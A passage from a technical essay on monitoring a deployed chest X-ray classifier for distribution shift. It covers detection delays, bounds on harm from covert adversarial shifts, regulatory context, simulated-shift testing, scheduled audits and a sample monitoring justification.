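 

The paper adapts CUSUM to this case by adding up the evidence from each observation, calculated for the stage the shift would have reached by then. The running total no longer has a simple update rule, so the detector checks only a limited number of recent times when the shift could have started.

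The delay is roughly the number of observations needed for their KL divergences to add up to ln γ. Suppose the hospital's lens degrades so that the mean score rises by 0.01 standard deviations per scan. After n scans the sum is about 0.01² × n³/6, which reaches ln γ = 9.21 at n = 82. If the lens degrades ten times more slowly, the delay is 381 scans, less than five times as long. A minimum rate of growth is often a reasonable assumption for wear and tear, but an opponent can choose to go slower.

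An operator may also want to ignore periodic change. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure follows daily and weekly cycles of demand. With one-day windows, the detector reacted to weekends. With one-week windows, it reacted mainly to the leak, because it misses cycles that repeat in every window. This works well for a leak, which isn't timed to match the window length as an opponent's change could be.

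### How much harm can stay hidden

Detection delay may be the wrong quantity to bound against an opponent, because a shift that is hard to detect may also do little harm. The opponent who fixes the coin tosses in advance can stay hidden forever, but if the sequence looks like fair tosses, it contains about as many heads as before. If heads are errors, the number of errors barely changes. Small shifts are also slow to detect, but they do little harm per observation.

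Suppose each observation has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong diagnosis, and the detector sees these losses. We can bound the total extra loss over T independent observations using three facts that *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) applies to hidden radio signals.

1. For the best test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to 1 minus the total variation distance between clean and shifted data.
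2. KL divergence adds up over independent observations. If the opponent holds the total at 1 and spreads it evenly, each observation has a divergence of 1/T.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance per observation is then at most √(1/(2T)).

The average of a loss between 0 and 1 can't rise by more than the total variation distance. The extra loss is therefore at most √(1/(2T)) per observation, and at most

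T × √(1/(2T)) = √(T/2)

in total. Over 10,000 observations that is about 71. Spreading the divergence unevenly only lowers the total.

A shift with a total divergence of 1 may still be detectable, because Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the best test's two error probabilities add up to at least 0.29. An opponent who wants that sum to be at least 0.9 can keep the total divergence to 0.02, but this lowers the limit on harm from 71 to 10.

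The figure of 71 assumes a normal error rate of 50%, which makes the losses as noisy as possible. At the hospital's 5% rate, extra errors are easier to detect, and a total divergence of 1 allows only about 31 beyond the 500 expected in 10,000 diagnoses. This limit doesn't apply if the detector doesn't receive the losses, as when every label flips and it receives only scans.

### The square-root law

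The same square-root limit applies to secret communication, with hidden bits in place of harm. Bash and colleagues consider a sender who transmits over a noisy channel while a warden listens for any transmission. They prove that the sender can hide at most on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel. If the sender tries to send more, either the warden almost certainly detects it or the receiver can't read the message reliably. The signal power must shrink like 1/√n, which makes the KL divergence per use shrink like 1/n, as in the calculation above.

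*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) derives the exact constants under a constraint on total KL divergence. For channels with finitely many symbols, the result requires that no mixture of the non-silent symbols looks like silence to the warden. Otherwise the sender could imitate silence while transmitting, much as the opponent imitated fair coin tosses.

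Hiding the time of transmission helps a sender only a little. In *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014), the sender secretly picks one of many time slots. The warden has to watch them all and set a higher threshold, because the noisiest of many empty slots can look like a signal. The number of bits the sender can hide grows only by a factor of the square root of the logarithm of the number of slots. Going from a thousand slots to a million multiplies it by about 1.4.

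These wardens collect all their data before deciding. In *LPD Communication*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead give the warden a sequential detector such as CUSUM, and let the sender choose both the power and the duration of the transmission. The sender succeeds by finishing before the alarm. A delay guarantee for a permanent shift doesn't rule this out, because a short shift may end before the bound applies.

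*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) measures the damage from a permanent shift as the size of the shift multiplied by the delay. Its exact formulas for continuous observation agree closely with the delays computed earlier for small shifts. The table shows the damage at γ = 10,000 when CUSUM is given the shift in advance.

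| Shift in the mean | Delay | Shift × delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 56 |

A large shift triggers the alarm too soon to do much damage, and a tiny one does too little damage per observation. The maximum damage is 77, and it grows in proportion to √γ. Raising γ from 10,000 to a million barely delays the alarm for a large shift, but it lets a careful opponent do ten times as much damage. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes randomly varying the average time between false alarms, so that the detector is strict in some periods and lenient in others.

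### Bounding the harm

A detector can limit the total harm without knowing the shift, even if the opponent has all three powers. For example, the earlier bet on the hospital's errors, with a permitted error rate of 5%, can be designed for a rise to 5.7%. Each error then adds 0.131 to the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, and each correct diagnosis subtracts 0.0074. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the logarithm falls by 0.00047 per diagnosis on average. Each error beyond that rate leaves the logarithm 0.138 higher than a correct diagnosis would have.

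Start a new bet before every diagnosis, raise the alarm when any of them reaches 20,000 units, and inspect the classifier every 20,000 diagnoses regardless. As with the earlier combination of CUSUM and a clock, the average run length is at least 10,000. Now follow the bet that starts just after the shift. When the alarm comes, its logarithm is at most ln 20,000 plus one last error, or 10.03. On average, therefore,

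0.138 × (extra errors) − 0.00047 × (diagnoses) ≤ 10.03.

There are at most 20,000 diagnoses, so the expected number of extra errors is at most about 141. If inspections happened only on a fixed schedule, once every 10,000 diagnoses, an opponent who makes every diagnosis wrong could cause 9,500 extra errors.

This bound holds even if the opponent raises and lowers the error rate from scan to scan after the shift while watching the gambler's wealth. There is probably room for improvement, since an opponent using a steady shift can cause only about 17 extra errors against a detector that knows the new error rate. But some harm of order √γ is unavoidable.

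The bound assumes that the hospital learns the true diagnosis for every scan it counts, that the opponent can't tamper with those diagnoses, and that the normal error rate never exceeds 5%, whatever has happened before. If the hospital confirms a random 20 of its 500 daily scans, the 141 errors are only those among the confirmed scans, and the bound for all scans is about 3,500. This larger bound also requires that the opponent not know which scans the hospital will check. Errors that occur while the hospital waits for results add to the total.

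Without labels, the hospital can instead limit the share of scans an opponent controls. If the dishonest clinic supplies 2% of all scans and can't affect the others, it can cause at most 200 extra errors per 10,000 scans. Inspecting every 10,000 scans then limits the total harm to 200 extra errors, provided the 2% figure is correct and the inspection is thorough enough to find the problem.

An opponent may also be limited by needing the shift to have a minimum effect. If the scheme pays only when the error rate is at least 10%, and the clinic has to keep the rate that high without a break, the earlier bound of 480 labelled diagnoses applies. The bound doesn't cover an opponent who can profit from short bursts.

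## Justifying a detector by the shifts expected in deployment

A delay bound helps the hospital only if the shifts that occur belong to the class the bound covers. Evidence that they do has to come from what the hospital knows about its scanners, patients and staff, and from tests on shifts like the ones it expects, because no theorem can prove it.

### From expected causes to a shift class

An operator can start with a list of possible causes of shift. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, names several in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025): changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs, health care infrastructure, user behaviour, workflow and clinical guidelines. Before the hospital can calculate a delay, it has to state how each cause would change the data. The table does this for four causes and gives the delays calculated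 earlier for an average run length of 10,000.

| Expected cause | Shift class | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner fault | the mean score rises or falls at once by at least 0.5 standard deviations | about 80 scans |
| Degrading lens | the mean score rises by at least 0.01 standard deviations per scan | about 82 scans |
| Winter pneumonia | the pneumonia rate rises from 5% to at least 20%, and each class looks as before | about 185 scans |
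| Revised guideline | the error rate rises from at most 5% to at least 10% | at most 480 confirmed diagnoses |

The minimum shift sizes are the hardest part to defend. Past incidents help, but a short record is weak evidence. Suppose three earlier scanner faults moved the mean score by 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4 standard deviations. If the next fault is drawn from the same distribution as these three, it has a one in four chance of being the smallest of the four. With nine past faults, the next one still has a one in ten chance of being smaller than all of them.

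It is usually better to set the minimum by the harm a shift causes. The hospital can take labelled scans, blur them more and more until the classifier's error rate reaches 10%, and measure how far the mean score has moved. If it has moved by 0.5 standard deviations, a monitor with that minimum covers every harmful degree of blur, provided that more blur always moves the score further. Other faults will give other values, and the minimum for the class has to be the smallest of them. If one fault raises the error rate to 10% without moving the score, a monitor of the score can't cover that fault, whatever the minimum.

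Some expected changes don't need a statistical detector. The hospital can declare an operating domain, such as frontal chest X-rays of adults from two named scanner models, and have software check each file against it. If a scanner is replaced with a different model, the software can detect the change at the first scan from the model name in the file header. The hospital also knows the date of a planned change, so it can label a sample of scans from the new machine in the first few days and compare the error rate with the old machine's. The shift class then only has to cover changes that these checks miss, such as a fault inside an approved scanner.

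### What regulators ask for

Regulators want developers to monitor deployed models, but mostly let them choose the statistical methods. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written plan included in the technical documentation, but it doesn't prescribe a statistical method.

The US FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains nonbinding recommendations for developers. MedTech Dive reports that the draft covers monitoring after deployment because models may become less accurate over time. In its later request for comment, which it says is not guidance, FDA asks which tools developers use to monitor devices, what triggers a closer assessment, how they define and respond to a loss of performance, and how they balance automated monitoring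 against review by human experts.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It focuses on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too. Participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines and of good labelled data to compare a model's outputs with. They wanted baselines, and thresholds for how far a system could deviate from them before a review. One said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also list the best frequency of monitoring as an open question, and report that the right measures depend heavily on the use.

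Neither the NIST report nor the FDA request sets a maximum detection delay or specifies which shifts a monitor must cover, so an operator has to choose both and defend the choice. Apart from past incidents, the main evidence for that choice is how the detector performs on simulated shifts.

### Tests on simulated shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early test of shift detectors in *Failing Loudly*. They used two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, and simulated ten kinds of shift. These included added noise, rotated and zoomed images, images altered to fool the classifier, and the removal of examples of one class. They varied the strength of the shift and the share of images affected, and gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 images. Each detector ran a one-off test at a 5% significance level rather than monitoring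 a stream.

The best method ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's predicted probabilities for each class and corrected for the number of tests. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them. A simulation that corrupts every scan will therefore overstate how well a monitor detects a fault in one of the hospital's ten scanners.

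A detector's design can also assume a class of shifts without anyone having stated it. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv start with clean images and find, for example, a confidence level that at least 90% of new clean images should exceed. If only 80% of the images in a later window exceed it, the shortfall is ten percentage points. Their detector averages such shortfalls over ten levels and raises an alarm if the average is significantly above zero. They tested it on shifts of ImageNet photographs, ranging from simple noise to adversarial images, and found it more powerful overall than earlier methods across a wide range of window sizes. However, a fault that makes the classifier more confident on every image causes no shortfall. An operator who expects such faults would need the companion method they give, which uses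 upper limits.

Liu and colleagues' test is closer to deployment because the shift comes after a long quiet period. They used a standard set of 15 corruptions of ImageNet photographs, all at the highest severity, and monitored the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities. They set the detector's false-alarm probability at 5% and gave it 1,000 clean images for reference, then up to 8,000 more clean images followed by 2,000 corrupted ones. The table gives the median delay when the shift came after the full 8,000 clean images, over ten random orderings of the images for each corruption.

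| Corruptions | Restarting detector | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 31 | 165 |
| Blur | 45 | 220.5 |
| Noise | 54.5 | 250 |
| Digital | 130.5 | 425.5 |
| All 15 | 50.5 | 244.5 |

At 500 scans a day, the hospital would process 50 images in about two and a half hours. The mean delay was 91 images, well above the median, because a few corruptions took much longer to detect than the rest. An operator who has to promise a delay should look at those slow cases rather than the median.

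They also simulated a gradual shift, like that from a degrading lens, in which the mean of a normally distributed score rises by 0.015 standard deviations per observation. When the shift began after 4,000 unshifted observations, the median delay was 88 observations for their detector and 179 for the earlier method. Their delay theorem covers only a fixed post-change distribution, so the evidence for gradual changes comes from this simulation.

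Tests on data without a harmful shift are just as necessary. Rabanser and colleagues found that their detectors reported a shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. People had written the sixes slightly differently in the two sets. The difference was real but did not harm the classifier. In a hospital, a detector sensitive enough to find it could raise many alarms about harmless shifts.

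The opposite error, setting the threshold too strictly, is also common. Many detectors compare a sliding window with reference data and use a threshold designed for a single test. Successive windows share all but one observation, so their results are strongly correlated, and adding up the false-alarm risk as if the tests were independent greatly overstates it. In the experiments of *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, such detectors raised false alarms orders of magnitude less often than the stated limit. A threshold this strict makes real shifts take longer to detect. Running the monitor on several months of ordinary data would reveal either error.

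### From listed shifts to unlisted ones

A detector that does well on every shift in a test may still do badly on a new one. Rabanser and colleagues report results for each kind of shift separately, so we can check this. The table compares their best method with another that compresses each image using an untrained neural network and then applies an MMD test. Each entry is the share of shifts detected with 1,000 images, over about 30 runs.

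| Shift | Classifier's probabilities | Compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 87% | 100% |
| Medium rotation, displacement and zoom | 90% | 70% |
| Images altered to fool the classifier | 83% | 40% |
| Examples of one class removed | 40% | 30% |
| Light noise | 10% | 7% |

Someone who tested only on heavy noise would choose the second method and then miss most of the altered images. Even the better method, which detects 87% of heavy noise shifts, detects fewer than half of the shifts in which one class becomes rarer.

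The ImageNet results are similar. Liu and colleagues didn't tune their detector to any group of corruptions, so we can treat one group as unlisted and see how well the others predict its delay. An operator judging from noise, blur and weather would expect a median delay of 31 to 55 images, but the median for digital corruptions was 130.5. With only 100 reference images, the first three groups had medians of 47 to 119, while the digital corruptions had a median of 1,064.5.

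Catching every corruption on a list is weak evidence that a detector will catch the shifts that occur in deployment. If a detector catches all 15 corruptions on a list, and these are a random sample of deployment shifts, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most 18% of such shifts, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. But a detector tends to catch or miss corruptions of the same type together. If the 15 corruptions are equivalent to only four independent tests, the upper bound rises to 53%. Both bounds also assume random sampling, and lists of corruptions are not drawn at random from future shifts.

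Results carry over more reliably if the operator knows why the detector succeeded. In Liu and colleagues' method, an observation's rank is the fraction of reference scores at or below it, and ranks average about one half without a shift. The detector responds only to the part of a change in this average that exceeds an allowance for error in the reference sample. The allowance is 0.14 with 100 reference images and 0.04 with 1,000. If a corruption moves the average rank from 0.5 to 0.6, the delay guarantee covers it with 1,000 reference images but not with 100. This explains why their detector often missed changes in brightness when it had 250 reference images or fewer. An operator can measure the average rank for any new kind of fault to check whether the guarantee covers it, even if the fault resembles none on the list.

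A test on shifts held out of the design checks whether this reasoning works in practice. The hospital could run one as follows.

1. Group the simulated faults by mechanism, such as blur, noise, compression and patient mix, and set one or two groups aside.
2. Choose the score, the features and the threshold using only the remaining groups.
3. Fix the design, run it once on the groups set aside, and report those delays separately, including any shifts it missed.
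4. Include mild faults, and faults that affect only some of the scans.
5. If a harmful fault escapes, change the design and use a new group for the next test, because the old one is no longer unseen.

Splitting individual corruptions at random would be easier, but one kind of blur would then be used to design the detector and another to test it. Data from another hospital, with different scanners and patients, are an even better final test because the shift is real rather than imagined.

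### Changes the detector should ignore

An operator can also use expectations to decide which changes to leave out of the class. A water company looking for leaks doesn't want an alarm every weekend. The leak detector of Hinder and colleagues avoids this by comparing two adjacent one-week windows, so that a regular weekly cycle doesn't register as a change. They also tried windows of six and a half days, to check that the benefit came from matching the weekly cycle and not just from using a longer window.

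This is a good example of a class chosen from domain knowledge, and the company can verify the weekly cycle from its own records. However, the choice can delay detection, because the two windows differ most when one lies entirely before the leak starts and the other entirely after, which happens a week into the leak. A public holiday on a Wednesday also breaks the weekly cycle, so it could still cause an alarm. The demonstration involves only one leak, which isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate or a typical delay.

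Some harmless changes don't follow a fixed cycle. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* describes a skin lesion classifier used on patients whose ages vary over the day. The classifier was trained on patients of all ages, so the variation does no harm, but any small batch of recent images will differ from the reference data. Cobb and Van Looveren, who wrote the paper, had earlier proposed giving the detector a context variable, in this case age. The detector then reacts only to differences in the images that the difference in ages can't explain.

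For example, suppose the hospital's average score is 0.2 for patients under 65 and 0.4 for older ones. If 30% of daytime patients and 60% of night patients are over 65, the overall average rises from 0.26 to 0.32 every night. The average within each age group stays the same, so a detector that compares scores within age groups finds no change. It can still detect a scanner fault that raises the score in both groups. However, the hospital should permit only changes it has checked, because a sudden influx of patients over 90 would also count as a change in age, and the classifier may have been trained on very few of them.

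### Is drift detection ill-posed?

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) reject drift detection altogether, using "drift" to mean a change in distribution. They argue that the problem is ill-posed because a detector's answer depends on how it divides the data and because nobody can normally verify the answer.

In the main example, the mean of a normal distribution rises in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. To compare the start with the end, a detector has to split the data somewhere. If it splits them in the middle, as many detectors do, the averages of the two halves are only about five apart, and each half mixes several distributions. An early split represents the start well but the end badly, and a late split does the reverse. Choosing the right split would require already knowing the distributions the detector is meant to find.

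Real data streams rarely come with a record of when the distribution changed, so researchers often judge a detector by whether it improves a classifier that retrains after each alarm. Gower-Winter and colleagues' second point is that frequent retraining can improve a classifier even if the alarms are meaningless. They cite earlier comparisons in which detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point.

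They then compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real data streams, including electricity prices, weather, insect recordings and keystrokes. Each method predicted labels one at a time, receiving the true label after each prediction. Some combined a drift detector with a simple classifier and reset the classifier after each alarm. Others retrained on a fixed schedule or not at all. The table gives the median rank by accuracy, where 1 is best.

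| Method | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest, which uses drift detectors | 2 |
| Online forest without a drift detector | 3 |
| Random forest retrained on schedule, using all past data | 3 |
| Random forest retrained on schedule, using recent data | 4 |
| Best combination of a detector and a simple classifier | 9 |
| Random forest trained once | 14 |

The adaptive forest had an advantage because it could learn after every observation, while the scheduled forests had to wait. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made both online forests update on the same schedule, one of the two retrained random forests was the most accurate on all 11 streams. They ask what purpose a drift detector serves if keeping the data and retraining works best.

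The experiment is strong evidence for scheduled retraining when labels arrive immediately, but weaker evidence against detectors, because most of the difference in the table comes from the classifiers. A forest combines many decision trees and usually beats a single tree, with or without a detector. A fairer comparison keeps the classifier the same. With a single tree, the best detectors had a median rank of 9, against 13 for scheduled resets. On the stream of insect recordings with abrupt changes, the tree reached 61% accuracy with the best detector, 55% without any resets and 40% with scheduled ones. The scheduled resets came every 60 observations, so they probably discarded too much useful data. Picking the best of several detectors after seeing the results favors detectors somewhat, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 21 points.

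The problem raised by the argument about windows becomes well-posed once the operator states a pre-change distribution, a shift class and a limit on false alarms. It is hopeless if drift means any difference between any two observations' distributions, as the theorem about the unrestricted class also shows. The hospital doesn't have to discover what its scans looked like at the start, because it can compare new scans with the known set on which it validated the classifier. It also doesn't have to guess where to split the data, because CUSUM in effect tries every possible starting point for the shift.

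The need to verify alarms affects which claims are worth monitoring. An alarm that means "the error rate is now at least 10%" is easy to check by labelling a random sample of scans, whereas nobody can confirm one that means only "something has changed". Simulated faults and past incidents also have known dates, so the hospital can measure detection delays on them directly instead of inferring success from a classifier's accuracy.

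Gower-Winter and colleagues accept part of this. They write that their findings "do not mean that drift detection is pointless", and recommend working out where and how a distribution has changed, so that operators can act on it. Their criticism applies most strongly to a detector used only to trigger retraining. A hospital also wants to know when to stop relying on the classifier, which it can't learn from retraining.

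### Scheduled retraining and audits

Frequent retraining is often impractical for a medical classifier because labels arrive late and each new version needs testing. US rules also limit it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to a device that went through FDA's approval process generally requires a supplement to that approval, unless the change follows a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the permitted changes and their performance requirements. A hospital or manufacturer that wants to rely on retraining therefore has to prepare such a plan before the shift occurs.

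Retraining can also make a fault permanent. If the records system swaps the codes for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", a classifier that retrains on those records will learn to give the wrong answer. Someone should find the cause of an alarm before retraining on the new data. When retraining is appropriate, keeping the old data as well is usually sensible. On eight of the 11 streams in the comparison, the forest trained on all past data beat the one trained only on recent data. The exceptions were electricity prices and the two streams of insect recordings.

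For shifts outside the class, the simplest protection is a scheduled audit. The hospital draws scans at random, has radiologists read them without seeing the classifier's answers, and counts the classifier's errors. The audit's result gives the hospital a reason to act or carry on, unlike the clock, which raises an alarm regardless of the data. An audit detects a rise in the error rate whatever the cause, including a pattern too fine for any input monitor to detect.

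About 400 scans are enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. In 400 scans, the classifier should make about 20 errors at the 5% rate and 40 at the 10% rate. If the hospital acts on 31 or more errors, the chance of acting wrongly when the rate is 5% is just over 1%, and the chance of missing a rate of 10% is just over 5%. If it uses 425 scans and acts on 33 or more errors, these chances fall to 0.9% and 4.9%.

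The number of scans needed depends strongly on the size of the rise. For the same two error probabilities, distinguishing 5% from 20% takes about 70 scans, while distinguishing 5% from 7% takes about 2,150. At two minutes per scan, a radiologist would need about 14 hours to audit 425 scans.

Suppose the hospital runs this audit monthly and draws the scans from the latest 1,000, which cover two days. False alarms then occur about once every nine years. If a shift raises the error rate to 10%, the first audit to use only scans from after the shift comes at most about a month later and detects it with 95% probability. Drawing from the whole month would make the shift harder to detect, because scans from before it would dilute the errors.

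The sample also has to be random. Scans with a confirmed diagnosis are convenient, but doctors tend to order further tests for patients who are seriously ill or hard to diagnose, so the error rate on those scans may be quite different from the rate on all scans.

An audit of all patients can miss serious harm to a small group. If the error rate rises from 5% to 60% for 2% of patients, the overall rate rises only to 6.1%, and the audit of 425 scans has about a 9% chance of reaching the limit. The hospital can protect such a group by auditing it separately, since 70 scans from that group would almost certainly reveal the problem.

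After an alarm, a quicker check may be enough to decide what to do first. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then have people label the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, they treat the shift as harmful. They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images. The method probably overstates the damage because it selects the most unusual images, so it is better for deciding whether to investigate than for estimating the error rate.

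### A sample justification

The hospital could write the following one-page justification for its chest classifier. The test results are invented, but the delays and error probabilities come from the calculations above and in earlier sections.

**System and operating domain.** The classifier looks for pneumonia in frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken with two approved scanner models. Software rejects files from any other source. The classifier processes 500 scans a day, and doctors confirm the diagnosis for 20 of them, chosen at random.

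**Shift class.** We monitor two kinds of lasting change:

- a rise or fall of at least 0.5 standard deviations in the mean confidence score, after adjusting for patients' ages
- a rise in the error rate from at most 5% to at least 10%, whatever the cause

We chose 0.5 because it was the smallest movement among the simulated scanner faults that raised the error rate to 10% and clearly affected the score. We permit changes in the mix of ages between 18 and 90.

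If scores are roughly normal and independent, the score monitor should raise an alarm within about 80 scans (four hours) of a shift on average. The error monitor should take at most 480 confirmed diagnoses (24 days) on average, plus the time doctors need to confirm them. When nothing has changed, we expect at most one false alarm every 20 days from the score monitor and one every 500 days from the error monitor.

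**Evidence.** We simulated 12 faults, each just strong enough to raise the error rate to 10%. Nine moved the mean score by at least 0.5 standard deviations. We rely on the error monitor for the other three. We did not use four of the 12 faults, all involving compression or resizing, in the design. The score monitor detected three of these four after 30, 55 and 70 scans on average and missed the fourth. On 100,000 past scans with no known fault, it raised eight alarms, fewer than the ten we allow.

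When the detector raises an alarm, an engineer checks the scanner the same day, and a radiologist reads 70 recent scans chosen at random. If the classifier is wrong on nine or more, we stop using it until we find the cause. This check has a 96% chance of catching an error rate of 20%, but it often misses a rate of 10%. If the radiologist finds fewer than nine errors and the engineer can't explain the alarm, we run a full audit.

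The fallback is a monthly audit, also run after every planned change to scanners or software, in which radiologists read 425 random scans from the previous two days. We stop using the classifier if it is wrong on 33 or more. The radiologists do not use the diagnosis codes in the records system, so the audit still works if those codes are wrong.

We give no delay bound for error rates between 5% and 10%, for faults that come and go, or for harm confined to a small group of patients. Every three months we audit 70 scans from patients over 80, because the classifier was trained on few such scans. The head of radiology reviews this document once a year and after any harmful shift that the monitors missed.
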